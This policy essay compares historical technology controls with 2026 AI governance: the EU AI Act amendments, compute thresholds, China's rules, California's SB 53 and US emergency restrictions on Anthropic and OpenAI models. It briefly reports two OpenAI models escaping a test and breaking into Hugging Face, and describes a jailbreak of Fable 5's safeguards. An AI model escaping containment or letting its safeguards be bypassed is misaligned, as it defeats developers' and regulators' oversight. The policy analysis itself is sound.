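| Physical bottleneck | Yes, plutonium and enriched uranium | Weak, since ordinary laboratories could do much of the work | None for software | None |
| Time to first binding rule | One year from the first test for a US law, over 24 years for the treaty | Under two years from Boyer's 1973 talk for funded laboratories | None, because older export controls already applied | About a year from the 2013 agreement in the EU, over eight in the United States |
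| Result | Few states have the bomb | No known disaster, and gradually looser rules | Most export controls removed in 2000 | A narrower control and a continuing spyware trade |

The speed of technological change explains surprisingly little in these cases. Recombinant DNA was only a few years old and progressing quickly in 1975, as Grace notes in a case study of Asilomar, yet its rules came sooner than the nuclear treaty or the American rule on hacking tools. Existing authority seems to have mattered more. NIH could attach conditions to its grants, and Congress could give the government a near-monopoly on atomic energy because the government already owned the programme. The Commerce Department had legal power over exports of hacking tools but no comparable relationship with the people who used them. It learned much of what its draft rule would do from their complaints.

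The encryption case suggests that when the private sector leads, a government can lose control of a technology as well as information about it. The NSA knew the subject well, but officials could not control companies in other countries or programmers who published their work. Foreign competition then made the remaining controls expensive. A right to inspect AI companies would therefore solve only part of the problem, even if inspectors understood everything they saw.

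Nuclear technology is the only case in which governments kept lasting control over who could have the technology, and the only one with a strong physical bottleneck. AI resembles both nuclear technology and encryption, because its chips are scarce but a published model spreads much as PGP did.

These are reasonable lessons, but four cases can't prove them. Speed, private leadership, competition and a physical bottleneck make 16 combinations even if each is only present or absent, and the table contains at most four. Nuclear technology combined government leadership, few rivals and a bottleneck, so the table can't show which of these made control last. The worst dangers people feared from recombinant DNA turned out not to exist, an advantage unrelated to these conditions. If an early experiment had caused an epidemic, people would probably remember Asilomar as a failure of self-regulation.

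The cases also influenced one another. Pollack was thinking of Hiroshima when he described Berg's experiment. Critics of the intrusion-software control compared it with the encryption disputes, and people who had seen one control fail were better prepared to oppose another.

The apparent link between private leadership and weak control may depend on which cases the table includes, and adding chemical weapons would weaken it. Private companies in many countries make dual-use chemicals, but Wasil and colleagues describe how 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and lets inspectors look for banned production in any member state. Although Syria used chemical weapons despite joining, the convention is still much stronger than anything governments achieved for encryption or hacking tools.

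## Laws written while AI was changing

The definition in the control on hacking tools covered too much. The European Commission had the opposite problem with the AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal classified AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and left most others alone. General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because a company that trains one can't know whether its customers will use it to sort job applications or write poems.

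### The AI Act after ChatGPT

EU member governments had begun discussing general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's success made the subject one of the main disputes of 2023. The changes to the Commission's proposed AI Act included a separate chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

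The EU AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. These developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable models) must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

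Nobody could enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict access to them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, found them less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

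The office's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post.

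The high-risk rules fared much worse. They set broad requirements, for example on data quality and human oversight, and rely on technical standards to explain how a company can meet them. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. National governments were late too. They had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026.

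In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a delay to the high-risk rules. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied.

| Part of the AI Act | Original law | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
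| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure it is sufficient | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Banned practices | Eight | Nine, the last from 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | The same for new systems, but 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
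| Duties for general-purpose models | From August 2025, with enforcement a year later | Same dates |
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 operations | The same |

The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which legislators added last, has so far needed the least rewriting. It has one regulator instead of 27 national systems, and its duties don't depend on finished standards. The Commission had not even requested any by October 2026. But four months of enforcement is too short to show that the chapter works.

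Slow preparation explains the delays better than rapid AI progress does. The standards bodies would have been late even if models had stopped improving in 2023, but the speed of AI progress makes the delay matter more. If the time horizons METR measures double every 3.6 months, they will grow about 22-fold in the extra 16 months before the rules on hiring and credit apply. That figure overstates how much those uses will change, since METR's tasks have little in common with sorting job applications.

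Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time", because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. This criticism is fair for the new dates, but the amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved AI in machinery mostly under separate machinery rules.

The ninth ban, also a real addition, covers AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Software for making such fakes spread after legislators had finished the original list. A developer breaks the new rule if it intends its system to produce this material, or if the system foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union judges those safeguards against the state of the art, so the rule becomes stricter as filters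 improve, without amendment.

### The compute threshold

Legislators also needed a way to identify models that pose systemic risk, which companies could apply early. Before training ends, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, but the developer knows how many chips it has booked and for how long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as an objective measure that allows early action, and adds that tests of a model's abilities can't cover every risk.

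The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about twice that, so the threshold was a little below the best models of 2023. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Meeting the threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that developers may contest the classification. The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose.

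One official method calculates the total from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of training in seconds, *H* the most operations a chip can do per second, and *U* the share of that maximum it achieves. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, applies this formula to one stage of training, in which 16 chips ran for 10,674 seconds. Each chip could do 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second and achieved 30% of that, so the stage took 1.15 × 10^20 operations. The developer's largest model took about 4.6 × 10^23 operations in all, less than a twentieth of the threshold. At the same 30%, 10,000 of these chips would cross the threshold in about 17 days.

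A second method needs no information about chips. It multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

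In DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on a broad exam of general knowledge and Llama scored 88.6%. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-V3 scored 59% to Llama's 51%. The two models were therefore about equally capable, but the law presumes systemic risk only for Llama, which took eleven times as much computation to train. DeepSeek-V3 needed less computation because its training methods were better, and such methods keep improving.

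Another weakness of the threshold is that it ignores computation at run time. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in a single pass. A model trained with only 10^24 might reach the same ability by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent and a computer can check each result, 22 attempts will produce at least one working exploit about 90% of the time.

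The threshold also covers models it wasn't meant for. Neither Llama 3.1 nor DeepSeek-V3 is close to the frontier today. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, object that many more models will pass such thresholds than legislators intended, so rules written for exceptional models will end up applying to ordinary ones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26. This would free many ordinary models from the extra duties, but it would also make it even easier to build a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold. Lowering it would have the reverse effect. No single number can solve both problems, because the relation between computation and ability is changing.

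The Act has two partial remedies. First, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, partly because of the unusual data it takes in and produces. But officials would have to notice such a model before they could designate it. Second, when a developer makes a small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's answers, the larger model's computation counts toward the small model's total. This works only if the developer is honest about where the small model came from. In general, the thresholds depend on figures that companies report about themselves.

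The World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of computation, so its definition doesn't go out of date. However, a company can't be sure whether it is covered until someone has tested its model, and the tests also have problems.

Ansari would keep the training threshold as a first filter and add controls on the use of models, such as monitoring by cloud providers. He rates 15 of 20 such controls as technically available now, but finds none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring every request also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the chips in a training run does.

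### China's four-month rule

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. It and six other bodies issued the final version in July, and the rules took effect on 15 August.

The regulator could move this quickly because it didn't need a new statute. China's legislature had already passed broad laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the new measures were based on them. Officials had also written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media in the previous two years, so they already had a registry of algorithms and a procedure for security assessments. The US National Institutes of Health didn't need a new statute either in 1976, when it attached its gene-splicing guidelines to existing grants.

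Officials changed the draft considerably after a consultation that lasted only a month. The draft would have made companies responsible for ensuring that training data and output were true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could promise. Officials replaced this with a requirement to take effective measures to improve accuracy. They also dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model after it produced forbidden content, and exempted AI that companies research or use without offering it to the public.

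A standards committee didn't publish detailed requirements for the security assessment until February 2024, six months after the rules took effect. Until then, companies had to either ask officials what they would accept or guess. The gap didn't stop launches, since regulators approved the first group of chatbots at the end of August 2023, but it left much to official discretion.

The larger drawback is that the assessments concentrate on what a chatbot tells the public, which the rules require to reflect "core socialist values". A chatbot could do well on political questions and still be good at breaking into networks. The exemption for internal use also leaves out unreleased models, which may be the most capable. The speed depended on a regulator that faced no contested vote and little risk of losing in court. A democracy could not match that speed without giving up protections that many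 people value more than fast rules.

### SB 53 and "trust but verify"

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025, and its main duties began in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also give California summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

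Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, while an EU fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover could reach €300 million.

"Trust but verify" means that companies design their own precautions, because they know the technology best, and the state checks their claims. This helps when technology changes quickly, because a company can adopt a better test without waiting for legislators, while the legal duty to publish and follow a framework stays the same. But a company can also fulfill that duty by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

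In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and identify three things California still has to strengthen. The first is the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate models. Without them, hardly anyone can verify the published frameworks. An earlier draft of the law required annual outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

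California also has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and officials have to decide which reports are urgent. Even so, California is ahead of most governments. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The third gap concerns AI that fully automates AI research and so begins to improve itself. This would happen inside a company, perhaps months before any public release. Progress could then become so much faster that quarterly summaries would be of little use, because a model could change greatly within the quarter.

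The report's list is reasonable, though some of its contributors have a stake in the outcome. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. If states choose different deadlines, a company will probably build one reporting system to meet the strictest, so a single state can in practice set the deadline for all of them.

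### Ways to keep a rule current

Europe and California both expected their laws to become outdated. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without passing a new one. It first consults experts, and then Parliament and the member governments have three months to object, or six if they ask for more time. By contrast, the law that postponed the high-risk rules took eight months to pass, even though everyone involved wanted it done quickly.

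The threshold can be updated, but it was still 10^25 when Ansari surveyed such rules in September 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that nobody has settled how an expert panel would choose a new figure. A formula could tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, but companies often keep secret how much compute their training runs use. Delegated acts also can't change a law's essential elements, which new kinds of AI often call into question.

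Codes of practice are easier to revise, because experts and companies write them together outside the legislature. The EU's code for general-purpose models explains the Act's broad duties in chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show this another way. The code was due in May 2025 but came out in July, three weeks before the duties began, and Meta refused to sign it.

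The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act. The European Union justified this by saying that the codes have limited legal effect and, unlike standards, don't give signatories a presumption of compliance. A code therefore stays current only as long as the companies it covers cooperate, and those companies have some influence over its contents.

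An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier support sunset clauses because they make a rule's supporters prove that it works. But a deadlocked legislature can fail to renew a good law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protected companies that shared warnings about attacks, lapsed for six weeks during a government shutdown in the autumn of 2025, although few people had decided it was a bad law. Companies may also put off complying with a rule they expect to expire.

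Dickinson and Frazier also suggest the opposite device, a sunrise clause, which keeps a law from taking effect until the regulator and the standards are ready. The Commission's 2025 proposal contained one that would have started the high-risk rules some months after officials confirmed that standards were available, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member governments preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Fixed dates also remove an incentive to delay, since companies help write the standards and could gain by finishing them late.

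In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under an authority's supervision before it has to meet every rule. The company learns what the law requires, while officials see the technology in use and find out which rules fit it badly. Each EU country should have at least one sandbox by August 2027, and the 2026 amendments allow the AI Office to run another at EU level, with priority for smaller firms.

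Sandboxes suit a hospital's diagnostic tool much better than a frontier model. A trial with 50 patients has natural limits, but a supervised trial of a general-purpose model covers only a few of its millions of possible uses. Officials also learn mainly about companies that volunteer. The 29 experts in *Governing rapid technological change* broadly agreed that lasting AI rules depend more on enforcement than on technical detail. The paper presents this as a challenge to the EU's faith in sandboxes. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

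Outside auditors can keep up with technology by changing their methods while the law stays the same. A statute might require only that a competent independent body confirm a company's safety claims, and let that body choose up-to-date tests. Europe doesn't yet have enough approved bodies to apply its rules for high-risk AI. The 2026 amendments allow some bodies that already check products such as medical devices to assess AI for 18 months before they obtain approval under the AI Act.

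Audits can fail even when there are plenty of auditors, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays its auditor. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and restricted the other services auditors could sell to those clients. AI auditing has no such board and no equivalent of accounting standards.

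A government can also commit to reviewing its rules on a schedule. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviews every three or six months for AI that public bodies use, combined with triggers set in advance. For example, stricter access controls would start automatically if a model reached a certain ability. Nobody has tested the proposal in practice. The triggers would save the time officials would otherwise spend deciding how to respond, but only if someone measured the ability promptly. A body that reviews its rules every three months would also need staff who spend most of their time on the reviews.

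### The case against early statutes

All these devices rest on the assumption that a government should legislate early and correct the law over time. Dickinson and Frazier think legislators are much more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. They compare detailed AI statutes to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". Once a law is in force, companies reorganise around it, and consultants and compliance departments come to depend on it, so even a bad law is hard to remove.

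The AI Act supports this argument only in part. The EU amended it within two years, which is fast for such a large statute. But legislators mostly changed deadlines and eased obligations. They kept the structure proposed in 2021, with general-purpose models covered in a chapter added later.

Early laws also affect people outside the places that passed them. Dickinson and Frazier give the example of California's flammability rule for furniture. Manufacturers found it simpler to make one kind of sofa for the whole country, so sofas sold far from California also contained flame-retardant chemicals, whose health risks became clear only later. The AI Act likewise applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. A good safety rule would protect people elsewhere too, but people in Ohio can't vote in California to correct its mistakes.

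European experience supports their third objection, weak enforcement, better than the others. A law can require assessments that no official has the expertise to judge, which creates paperwork and an appearance of oversight. They cite US environmental impact statements, which may cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although government auditors found little information about the costs and benefits of the process. The AI Office has 36 evaluators to cover all the general-purpose models sold in Europe, and it could also end up collecting assessments it cannot judge. The remedy is to hire evaluators, which a government should do whether or not it legislates.

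Dickinson and Frazier would rely mainly on courts applying old principles such as reasonable care, with narrow, temporary statutes where those principles fail. Judges can adapt the principles to new facts, and lawsuits bring out information that companies would otherwise withhold, but courts mostly act after the damage is done.

Having no law also limits later choices, because practices become entrenched, in Collingridge's sense, even without one. If companies aren't required to keep their AI agents' logs, they will design systems that don't keep them, and their customers will build on those systems. If companies get used to deciding what an outside evaluator may publish, a later right of inspection will seem radical.

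An industry's unregulated habits can become the legal standard. A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care will usually look at what other developers do, so a careless company looks normal in a careless industry. Judges can depart from custom, as a US appeals court did in 1932. It held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time. Radios were cheap and their benefit was obvious, which made that judgment possible. Judges would find it much harder to decide what a whole industry should have done to test a frontier model.

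Governments risk locking in a mistake whether or not they pass a law, and the risk is smaller for some duties than for others. If SB 53's incident reports turn out to be useless, California can stop collecting them, and the companies will have lost some staff time. But if a government that never required such reports decides in 2030 that it needed them, it can't retroactively collect the ones from 2026.

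## Emergency control of AI models in the United States in 2026

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The order gave officials no power to block a release. President Donald Trump had campaigned against the order, arguing that it hindered innovation, and revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

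The government therefore had no standing right to information when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic itself decided to limit the model to certain companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, for defensive security work. Within three months, the government went from having no say over such releases to taking two models offline. It moved much faster than legislators in Brussels or Sacramento, which makes 2026 a good test of whether a government that acts quickly also makes good decisions.

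| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| 21 May | Trump decides not to sign an order on pre-release testing |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised version, Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts foreigners' access to both models, and Anthropic withdraws them for everyone |
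| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 1 July | Both Anthropic models are back |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| Early August | The White House finalises its testing framework but doesn't publish it |

### How Executive Order 14409 works

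The draft executive order that Trump rejected in May would have given the government 90 days with a new model. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the version he signed was nearly identical but cut the period to 30 days.

Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending computers. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening their own systems and to form a clearinghouse where officials and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. These measures could reduce the harm from any capable model, including foreign models that no American review would cover.

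The third section deals with new models. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. They consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that contains CAISI.
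2. The NSA's director decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
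5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defences.

The review period of up to 30 days comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. If a company gave banks and utilities a model three weeks before everyone else, the government could have it about seven weeks before the public did. A review can also be much shorter than 30 days. The order doesn't let officials extend the period or forbid a release when it ends.

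The same section ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute. The clause covers only that section. The order gives nobody a right to sue over it and leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after Trump signed the order.

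The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several gaps in the order. The order doesn't define a covered frontier model or provide new money. The review will miss dangers if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the period is too short. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen might never qualify.

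### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after launching the two models. The company had to cut off access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), it couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

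The government's information came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for the general public. The company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with White House officials that same Friday, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. US government partners and AISI had tested the safeguards before the launch, but neither that testing nor Anthropic's own checks prevented the dispute.

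The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had used a narrow jailbreak to find a few minor software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told the Wall Street Journal that such information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

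A side-by-side test of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could have shown whether both models gave attackers the same help. If they did, withdrawing one of them took little away from attackers. The benchmark the president had just ordered would have suited this test, but it wasn't due until August. If officials ran their own comparison before sending the letter, they didn't publish it.

Even if Sacks was right about the danger, the restriction was poorly targeted. The letter restricted only foreigners, but American criminals can use a jailbreak just as easily. In practice, the restriction also took the models away from American defenders and some of the Anthropic researchers who might have repaired the safeguards.

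Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had adequate safeguards for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), lifted the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July, 19 days after the first letter.

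### Whether using a model is an export

The June letter restricted the use of a program that stayed on Anthropic's servers, unlike the encryption rules of the 1990s, which restricted copies of a program sent abroad. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this restriction an unprecedented use of export law.

The legal theory has two parts. First, American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Second, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

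The weak point is whether Anthropic released any technology. Users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the model's parameters or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that giving someone potential access to a technology does not release it. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

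The government could reply that selling answers gives away part of the model, because rivals can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. This is a real concern, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing it. But the rules for ordinary software support the opposite view. The definition of a deemed export expressly excludes the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, partly reconstruct the source code from it.

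Rozenshtein suggested a better theory, that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something such as a cyberattack tool. This would support restricting dangerous answers, but the letter named two whole models. To justify also blocking harmless answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was disputed.

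The department's citations made its case look hasty. One cited regulation concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter also covered a student from Canada. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't reach it. In May 2025, the administration had also rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model parameters on the control list. That rule would have been a firmer basis for controlling the parameters, though not for restricting ordinary users who never receive them.

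Some lawyers took the theory seriously. Rozenshtein considered it plausible on its face, while the Harvard Law Review's essay found it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the last restrictions eight days later. Lifting them did not settle whether the department may restrict another model in the same way.

### The request to OpenAI

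On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it did this at the government's request. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

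The testing framework did not exist yet, so OpenAI was following a procedure with no written rules. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the treatment of Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat. That treatment probably influenced OpenAI, though the company said it cooperated because this was the best way to get the model to everyone sooner. OpenAI waited 12 days for a broad launch, less time than Fable 5 spent offline.

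A request of this kind is also harder to challenge than an order sent by letter. OpenAI's customers had no formal decision to contest, whereas Anthropic's customers could read the Commerce Department's order once Bloomberg had published it, and one critic challenged it in court.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House met its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the framework was complete and that officials were discussing the next steps. More than a month later, the public still had not seen it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

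Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued several agencies for documents on the government's AI testing framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

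In October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to its text, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). The last question mattered in practice to Britain, whose testers had just lost and regained early access.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. The benchmark's tasks, like other test questions, have to stay private, and a leak could also show attackers which weaknesses worry the government most. But an attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how a company can appeal. Those are the details a developer most needs to plan a launch, and a small company that officials haven't briefed can't plan around them.

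At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By early November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were complying.

### What happened to CAISI's reports

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026. It was the only US agency that regularly published its findings, but it stopped doing so in June.

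There is strong evidence that CAISI stopped publishing reports. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, states this as fact and adds that Congress began asking for the reason in August. The evidence about who told CAISI to stop is weaker. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources for its report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the new order. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISI. If the pause was meant to last only until the framework was ready, it should have ended in August, but CAISI was still not publishing in November.

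Within weeks, Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two senior White House officials, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued for publication mostly on the grounds of competition with China, because CAISI had exposed serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and American businesses had used those findings to decide what to avoid.

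In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent leader and its budget was still $10 million a year. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this could bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared that officials would soften findings that embarrassed the industry.

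A government can assess models well in secret, and the NSA has far more experience with cyberattacks than CAISI does. But if the results aren't published, a hospital deciding whether to use a model learns nothing from the assessment, and outside researchers can't find mistakes in it. Secrecy also made the government's decisions harder to defend. If CAISI had published a comparison of Fable 5 with its rivals in June, people could have judged whether Anthropic deserved different treatment.

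### How people judged the intervention

Supporters thought that oversight had to strengthen as models became more capable, and that officials should act before threats to national security emerged (summarised in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*). Mythos Preview's hacking ability had appeared with little warning, and Congress had passed no law for such a situation. If officials believed that Fable 5 would help attackers within days, waiting years for a statute would have been unreasonable.

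Even some of the strongest critics accept part of this argument. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases if a statute sets out a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. The dispute is therefore much more about how the government used its power than about whether it should have such a power.

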